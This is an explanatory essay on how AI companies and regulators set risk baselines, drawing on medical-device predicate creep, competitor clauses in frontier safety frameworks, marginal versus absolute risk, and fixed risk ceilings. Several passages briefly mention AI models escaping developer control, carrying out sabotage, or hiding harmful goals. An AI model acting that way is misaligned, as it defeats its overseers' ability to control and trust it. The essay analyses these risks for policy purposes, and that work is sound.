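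In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Australia's registry showed the problem within about nine months to a year, when the risk of repeat surgery was 2.62 times that of conventional total hips. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have found the problem before the implant went on sale.

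Gradual change was only part of the problem, because the chain also began with poor devices and DePuy combined features that nobody had tested together. One metal-on-metal hip then in use, the original Metasul, had good clinical evidence, but its cup contained a layer of plastic and its ball was at most 32 mm across. A strict reviewer who compared the ASR XL with the Metasul would probably have found them too different to approve the ASR XL based on resemblance.

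The FDA's 2014 guidance rejects comparisons that take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another with a different intended use. That might now prevent the comparison with partial hips. Manufacturers may still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use.

Like the ASR XL, a hip system made by Biomet reached patients on little evidence. Its clearance summary from the FDA (2004) has "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

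### When the predecessor has a recall

Two studies from January 2023 looked for a wider pattern. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* covers 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, used when there is a high probability of serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

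Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) estimates that a device that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall was 6.4 times as likely as a matched device to have a Class I recall itself (confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices whose predicates (the earlier devices they were compared with for clearance) had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. The confidence interval was wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points, because fewer than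 300 devices had predicates with that many ongoing recalls.

Neither study shows that a flawed predicate caused the later device's recall. Some types of device are hazardous in every generation, which could explain both recalls, and matching devices or adjusting the statistics can't fully rule this out. But a regulator doesn't need to know the cause to treat a recalled predicate as a reason to ask for more evidence.

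US law limits the FDA's power to reject predicates. A device remains eligible as a predicate unless the FDA has ordered it off the market or a court has ruled against it, so a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify it. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 that the agency was legally required to accept such predicates.

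A long chain of predicates can make the problem look worse than it is. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* links 32 of the 51 hip devices approved in the year to May 2020 to predicates recalled for design faults. Some of these links are indirect, and a new implant may have kept none of the faulty design.

Recall rates can't settle whether the FDA should replace the 510(k) shortcut with full reviews either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports a 32.0% chance of recall within nine years for devices with premarket approval and 12.6% for those with 510(k) clearance. These figures show that a full review doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that it is worse, because devices that need premarket approval tend to be more dangerous.

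Changes made after a full review also need attention, because *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that one additional approved modification a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

### How small increases add up

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for repeated clearances in which each device differs slightly from its predicate. Simple arithmetic shows why this can be dangerous. Suppose a regulator accepts any product that is at most 10% riskier than the one before it, and each manufacturer uses the whole allowance. If R₀ is the first product's risk, the risk after n steps is:

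Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

After ten steps it is R₀ × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original risk.

| Steps from the first product | Risk compared with the previous product | Risk compared with the first product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 6.73 |

Every product passes, although the risk has more than doubled by the eighth step. In the four-part safety claim, B changes with each product, so the limit on total risk keeps rising. If the regulator always used the first accepted product as B, no approved product could exceed 1.1 × R₀, so the second step, at 1.21 × R₀, would fail.

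Risk can drift upwards over successive products even if the regulator allows no increase. The French railway rule GAMAB allows none, but a product 10% riskier than the last could still be approved if tests can't detect the difference. The drift depends on most changes going the same way. If five products were each 10% riskier than the last and five were 10% safer, the final risk would be 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.95 times the original. Customers put steady pressure on AI models in one direction, because they want more ability and more access to tools.

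A fixed baseline stops the drift, but the baseline itself may be unsafe. If the FDA had compared the ASR XL directly with a hip from before 1976, the standard would still have been a device with a poor record. A fixed baseline can also become too lenient. If the risk of other products falls to a fifth of R₀, a regulator that still allows 1.1 × R₀ will accept a new product that is 5.5 times as risky as its competitors.

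MedTech Dive reports that the FDA discussed retiring older predicates in 2018, dropped the idea after public comments, and later issued draft guidance on choosing predicates. Age alone may be a poor reason to reject a predicate. Everhart and colleagues found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, perhaps because flaws in older devices have had more time to show up.

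### Whether the EU code allows the same drift

The EU chapter's wording suggests that a similarly safe model can't become the reference for the next one, though the chapter doesn't say so outright. Any reference model released after the chapter came out must have completed the full assessment, and the chapter refers to parts of that assessment that a similarly safe model may have skipped. A company that approves model B because it resembles model A would therefore have to compare the next model, C, with A rather than B.

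A company might reply that B completed everything the code required of it. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the permitted minor gains could add up. If ten successive versions each gained 2 points on a benchmark, the tenth would score 20 points above the model that had the full assessment. The chapter says that companies should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This favours the stricter reading. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

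Even on the stricter reading, a company can move the baseline by giving a newer model a full assessment. It must then show that the new model's risk is acceptable in itself, with a safety margin, and not just close to the old model's. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so if it loosens them over time, risk can still rise.

The code also lets models from before July 2025 serve as references without a full assessment, much as US law does for medical devices from before 1976. These older references can be a weak starting point. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found a mesh from before 1976 with 183 descendants. The FDA's public records contained no clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, though the summaries for six of them were missing.

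A new model can be approved for its resemblance to an earlier one only if it is no more capable than that reference model, apart from minor gains. AI models from before July 2025 are unlikely to serve as the reference for as many new models as later ones will, because models have improved so much since then that few at the frontier would qualify.

The EU code is stricter than US device law about references that turn out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time in AI; Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. During that period, the code's general rule still lets the company offer the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

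### What the shortcut saves

The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. Most will be well behind the frontier. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the provision for safer models "pretty broad ranging" and says it helps keep the code focused on the frontier.

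This approach can save evaluators a lot of time. The chapter suggests that they need at least 20 business days for most risks. Suppose a company releases a flagship model and four cheaper versions, and each needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the four main risks. At 20 days per evaluation, that is 5 × 4 × 20, or 400 days of work for an evaluation team. If the cheaper versions all qualify as similarly safe, the total falls to 80 days.

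Resemblance to an earlier model can also be good evidence of safety. A developer making a small revision to a model that millions of people have used for a year can draw on what it learned in that time, which no test before release can fully replace. This evidence applies only if people use the new model in much the same way as the old one.

In the worked example, the shortcut means outside evaluators don't have to repeat the cyber tests on the company's cheaper version. They can spend those days trying to get the version with command-line access to break into a network.

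## Using rival companies' models as the baseline

A developer can also compare a new model with one that another company already offers. If the rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on the new model may prevent little harm, because anyone it refuses can use the rival's instead.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a serious attack. A careless company's model helps half of those who ask, while a careful company's equally capable model helps only 1%. If everyone knows about both models and can switch freely, they all use the careless company's model and 500 get help. If the careful company then weakens its safeguards to match, some people will use its model instead, but the total is still 500. In the four-part claim, the rival's model is B, and the marginal risk of weakening the safeguards is zero because they weren't reducing the number of people who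 got help.

### Competitor clauses

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred directly or indirectly to the risk from competitors' models.

OpenAI added an explicit clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

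1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition is weak, because OpenAI could meet it by blocking 51% of dangerous requests if the rival blocks 50%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

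Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers them when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

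Google DeepMind's clause was narrower. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the option of lowering its security level for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is a sensible use of rival models as the baseline, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one they can download. The company also wrote in the September version that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

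Under Meta's framework of February 2025, rivals' models could affect whether a model reached the critical threshold. A model reached it only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would reach the threshold. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's model affects only the safeguards a dangerous model needs, not whether that model counts as dangerous.

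### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the company couldn't make a model safe enough.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception. A footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic now describes its old commitment as one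 that applied whatever other developers did, omitting the footnote.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the result depends on every company and none can secure it alone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

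Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The company had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and those results could neither rule out danger nor prove it. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible".

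The table shows how the two sets of standards differ in version 3.4. Its first row refers to ASL-3, the protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
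| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's second-highest level, SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong case that the models won't do this |

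Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee that it will. The gap is widest in the middle row. SL4 would protect a model's weights from theft by states, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had planned for a comparable standard under its old policy.

Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain, but did not weaken any already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now begins with a lower standard and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

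### The rules for relying on marginal risk

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models, but it must explain itself publicly. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and promises to acknowledge there when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the industry's total risk.

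Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then explain:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, now and in the future
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or building more capable ones
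- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve it too.

These rules make it harder for a company to use the argument quietly. If a company must write "the risk from AI is high, and we are going ahead", governments and journalists have a statement they can act on. Requiring the company to describe its advocacy is also useful, because a company that blames a collective action problem should be trying to solve it.

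But Anthropic decides whether the rules apply. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be moderate, it doesn't have to give any of the four explanations. If it decides that marginal risk played only a minor role, the board and trust don't have to approve the report. The trust can demand an outside review, which is a real check, but otherwise the policy requires one only when a report on an extremely capable model is significantly redacted. OpenAI also requires its own safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, and Anthropic's rules for marginal risk have no such condition.

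### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic also lists three situations in which its competitors' position would require it to do more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

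| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
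| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no entry for the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is level with it or ahead. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second applies only when *every* such competitor is careful, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from both. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and the current version adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. That freedom is worth having, but outsiders can't hold a company to using it.

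The burden of proof also determines what each company must do when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its own safeguards, so until then its standard stays the same. Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before either of its promises to delay takes effect. Without that evidence, it only has to follow its own plan. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so these defaults may often apply.

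### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In a 2025 paper on marginal risk, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguished two baselines that companies can easily confuse. A pre-AI baseline is the world before the AI models in question, for example with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models that people can use now. A company that compares its new model with rival models is using a post-AI baseline.

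Suppose that criminals would carry out 10 serious attacks a year with 2023 technology, and that today's models have raised the number to 30. A company then releases another model with similar abilities and safeguards, and the number rises to 31.

| Baseline | Attacks in baseline | Attacks with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI (2023 technology) | 10 | 31 | +21 |
| Post-AI (today's models) | 30 | 31 | +1 |

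If the tolerance is 5 extra attacks a year, the model is safe by the second baseline but not by the first. Each company selling a model today might also truthfully report that withdrawing it would prevent only one or two attacks, because criminals would switch to the others. Together, these companies' models are responsible for 21 extra attacks, but that total doesn't appear in any single company's marginal risk. If every new release joins the baseline for the next, the total can keep rising, as risk can over a long chain of medical devices.

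A company needs the post-AI baseline to work out what difference its own decision will make. A government that relied on company reports each showing an increase of one would be badly misled about how much danger AI has brought, so it needs the pre-AI baseline instead.

For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. People already had capable chatbots that year, so the label "pre-AI" is slightly loose. It fits OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 better.

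OpenAI uses a baseline from before AI models to decide whether a model reaches its High level in biology, but it can use a baseline that includes existing AI models when it judges safeguards. This is reasonable as long as readers can tell which comparison supports which conclusion. Otherwise, a company could admit that a model is dangerous by the first baseline and then call its release safe by the second.

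### What a company can know about its rivals

Before lowering a safeguard, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change won't meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably do any of this.

Developers struggle to measure even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A rival's published scores may come from different tests or may be exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and two different methods can work equally well. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to believe its own safeguards are good and its rival's are poor.

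These objections are much weaker when the rival model has open weights. Anyone can download and test such a model, as Anthropic did with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and it is a permanent part of the baseline. But open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a company with the most capable model has no equally dangerous open model to compare it with. The argument is therefore strongest for models that are no longer at the frontier.

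### When a rival's model is not a substitute

Even perfect knowledge of the rival's model would not be enough to tell whether weakening the safeguards adds harm. In the example of the 1,000 would-be attackers, it added none only because every attacker could switch freely between models and tried just one. The table shows the results when those assumptions change but the rates stay at 1% and 50%.

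| What the 1,000 people do | Get help if the careful company stays strict | Get help if it weakens its safeguards | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch freely and try one model | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 300 use only the careful company's model, and the rest use the careless one's | 353 | 500 | 147 |
| All try both models | 505 | 750 | 245 |

In the second row, the 300 may not know that the other model is less strict, or may find it difficult to run. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, though moving from a hosted model to an open one can take skill and equipment. The last row assumes that the two models refuse independently, so attackers have two good chances instead of one. They may gain even more if the models have different strengths and they use each for the part of the job it does better.

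Substitution hardly applies to accidents, because someone who receives dangerous health advice from a chatbot was not looking for a chatbot that would give it. Suppose the careful company has 200 million users and the careless one has 50 million, and that bad advice seriously harms 1 user in a million with strict safeguards and 5 in a million with weak ones. If the careful company stays strict, 200 of its users and 250 of its rival's are seriously harmed, 450 in total. If it lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1,250. Its strict safeguards therefore prevent 800 cases of serious harm, and they would prevent just as many if the rival were careful too.

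The risk that a model escapes its developer's control also adds up across models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second model like it would roughly double the chance of an escape, and the two might make each other more dangerous if they interacted. A competitor clause that covers "severe harm" in general doesn't separate this risk from misuse, where the argument for the clause has some merit.

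### How one company can lower everyone's standard

If every company may relax its safety standards when one rival does, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It could happen quickly, because a single careless release would give every competitor an excuse to relax at once. They also describe a slower version, in which each company makes a small change and nobody adds them up.

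The reasoning would seem strange in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They mention biological research as a partial exception, because another laboratory adds less risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict outside supervision, so a careless one can't simply lower the standard for the rest.

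A company that weakens a safeguard may also face a legal risk. It would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the resulting harm, because it had installed the safeguard itself.

### A small number of developers

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If there are between three and ten of them and they contribute equally, each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of the risk. This makes frontier AI different from common examples of collective action problems, such as pollution, where one driver among millions makes almost no difference by staying at home.

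If AI developers together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, the expected loss is 10 million lives. If five developers contribute equally and their risks add up, each accounts for 2 million of those lives. A company that removed its own share of the risk would therefore save 2 million lives in expectation, even if the other four carried on as before.

If a company stopped its model from helping attackers, some of them would switch to a rival's model, so the company might save fewer people than its share of the harm suggests. That doesn't mean it bears no responsibility for the attackers it helps. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five companies' mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have died without its mine. Some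 courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise companies could together kill someone and none would be to blame. Applied to the mines, Meta's test of whether a disaster needs "this particular model" would excuse all five companies.

### Whether a careful company should stop alone

Anthropic's best reply is about pausing, which would hurt a company much more than running a filter would. A careful company that stops building frontier models may lose the money, staff and influence that let it do safety research and shape the rules. The most capable models would then come from companies that care less about safety.

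Whether this justifies carrying on depends on how the other companies respond. In an invented example, the others create a 10% chance of catastrophe if the careful company stops. If it carries on, it adds 1 percentage point of its own, but its research and example reduce the others' risk to 8%. The total is about 9%, so carrying on is safer. But if competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 11%, the total is about 12% and stopping is safer. Nobody has measured how a careful company changes the others' risk, and any company can believe that it is the careful one.

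A temporary pause may also set a company back less than the argument assumes. OpenAI's pauses in training in August 2026 didn't stop it from releasing Astra in early September. This shows that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but it is little evidence about a pause of a year or more, the kind that might let a competitor take over.

The reply is an even weaker reason to lower ordinary safeguards. A company can refuse to help with biological weapons without losing its place at the frontier, and Anthropic found it could run its ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost.

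Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but changed their minds after looking more closely. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Keeping the old promise and its footnote would also have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

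Anthropic agrees that regulation would be the better solution. It writes that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their models are safe, and whether each argument is good enough. If such a body held every developer to the same standard, a careful company would have much less to fear from a careless one.

Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice lets companies compare themselves with open models when they decide how well to protect a model from theft, but find it unclear whether companies may do the same for other safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The rule makes no exception for when rivals are careless, though OpenAI still decides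 what level is acceptable.

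## Fixed limits on risk

When companies measure themselves against each other, they can all meet their own standards while the total risk rises. A fixed limit prevents this by removing the baseline from the four-part claim and making T a ceiling on the whole risk. For example, a factory owner whose machines exceed a fixed limit on worker deaths can't defend them by showing that another factory's machines kill more workers.

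### Three bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, traces the bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top band are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask anyone to reduce them further. People tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of the benefits, but only if whoever creates the risks keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

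Each boundary is an individual's chance of being killed in a year. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries around the world generally use 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. The bottom band covers risks below 1 in a million for both groups.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people share the risk. A plant that exposes one guard to a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death is in the middle band, and so is a plant that exposes 10,000 neighbours to the same risk. The first would kill someone about once in 20,000 years and the second about once in two years. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents, which makes the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000.

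Other industries count different things, so their numbers are hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues quote the aviation and nuclear limits below, and the last row comes from US rules for commercial rocket launches.

| Activity | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous work | 1 in 1,000 a year | The death of one particular worker |
| Living near hazardous industry | 1 in 10,000 a year | The death of one particular member of the public |
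| Running a major industrial site in Britain | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills at least 50 people |
| Flying an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | A failure that prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely |
| Running a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The death of one particular person |
| Launching a rocket in the US | 1 in 10,000 per launch | The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the whole public |

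The aviation figure looks by far the strictest partly because it applies to each type of failure separately and to a single hour of flight. If an airliner had 100 possible failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a year.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk below the ceiling may still be too high under ALARP. A British court explained the idea in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still quotes. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

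The gross disproportion test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a machine guard costs £300,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death each year for 20 years. On average, it would prevent 0.2 deaths, a benefit worth £200,000. A cost-benefit analysis would reject the guard, but a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the owner should probably fit it. If the guard cost £10 million, the owner could reasonably refuse.

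No fixed ratio determines when disproportion becomes gross. HSE gives cost less weight as the risk increases, and in the top band cost cannot justify accepting the risk.

ALARP also tightens the standard over time. If the price of the £10 million guard fell to £250,000, the owner would have to fit it, even though the machine was no more dangerous. A company that only had to stay under the ceiling would have no reason to fit the guard.

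### Where the limits come from

These limits are fixed in that a careless competitor can't loosen them, but people chose them, partly by comparison with risks that society already accepted. Risktec explains that HSE set the ceiling for workers at 1 in 1,000 because this was close to the risk that people in high-risk jobs already faced.

The aviation limit has a similar history. According to European guidance, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

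Britain's nuclear limits came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its chairman, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could express a view. Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

Public opinion can also support stricter regulation than the measured risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed licensing companies that run such activities. Licensing was normally used for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants, and the historical risk of death from adventure activities was low. The public supported the proposal anyway, and it became law in 1996. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) attributes this support to the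 very high standard of care that society expects from organisations that look after young people.

In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

### A ceiling for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, is defined only by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer to the harm people want to avoid.

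A ceiling for AI can't simply copy the limits for individuals. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would be exactly at HSE's limit for the public, but the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths allows a site an average of one death per century. To keep to that average, an event that killed all 8 billion people would need a probability below 1 in 800 billion a year, which nobody could demonstrate for any technology.

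Even so, a yearly ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for a global catastrophe would be demanding if it covered the whole industry. Five developers with equal shares would get 1 in 50,000 each:

(1 / 10,000) ÷ 5 = 1 / 50,000

If each company instead treated the whole 1 in 10,000 as its own allowance, the industry's risk would be about 1 in 2,000, five times the ceiling, even though each company could correctly report that it was within the limit. Someone must therefore divide the ceiling among the companies, and divide it again when a sixth company enters, reducing each share to 1 in 60,000. Equal shares may also be wasteful, since a company whose models are well behind the frontier might need very little of its allowance.

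Adding the developers' risks in this way suits rare accidents better than misuse, because a criminal refused by one company may go to another.

Risk also accumulates over time. Suppose each new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 releases is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

| Number of releases | Total risk at 0.1% each | Total risk at 0.01% each |
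|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

Five companies that each released four models a year would reach a hundred releases in only five years. A 0.1% risk might seem tolerable to a company deciding about one model, but a government that wanted to keep the total risk from all hundred below 1% would have to hold each release to about 0.01%.

The total risk could be lower than 9.5% if the releases are not independent. For example, the risk from all 100 models might depend on whether a shared training method produces models that hide harmful goals. The total would then stay close to the 0.1% risk of a single release, because either the method is sound and no model causes a catastrophe, or it is flawed and the first model might cause one. But a developer would need evidence of this dependence before using it to justify a higher risk per release.

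A company may also face several kinds of risk at once, and Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to combine them. For example, it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Existing safety frameworks mostly handle each danger separately, so a model could fall just under the limits for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, yet have a total risk nearly three times any one limit.

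### How much risk companies say they accept

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which looked for such limits in the frameworks of twelve AI companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

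The companies did particularly badly on stating their risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies described the harms they wanted to prevent, and xAI gave figures for them: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But no company said what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. No company documented how it had set its tolerance, and hardly any had asked outsiders for guidance.

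The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company that makes careful estimates in private may score badly. The lack of an acceptable probability in the frameworks is more certain, because anyone can check it by reading them. Even a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do this well.

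Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company moved away from its unilateral commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies it covers had published safety frameworks, and their thresholds were "rarely quantitative". The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. The index partly confirms SaferAI's findings but isn't fully independent of them, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A separate panel of seven experts did the grading.

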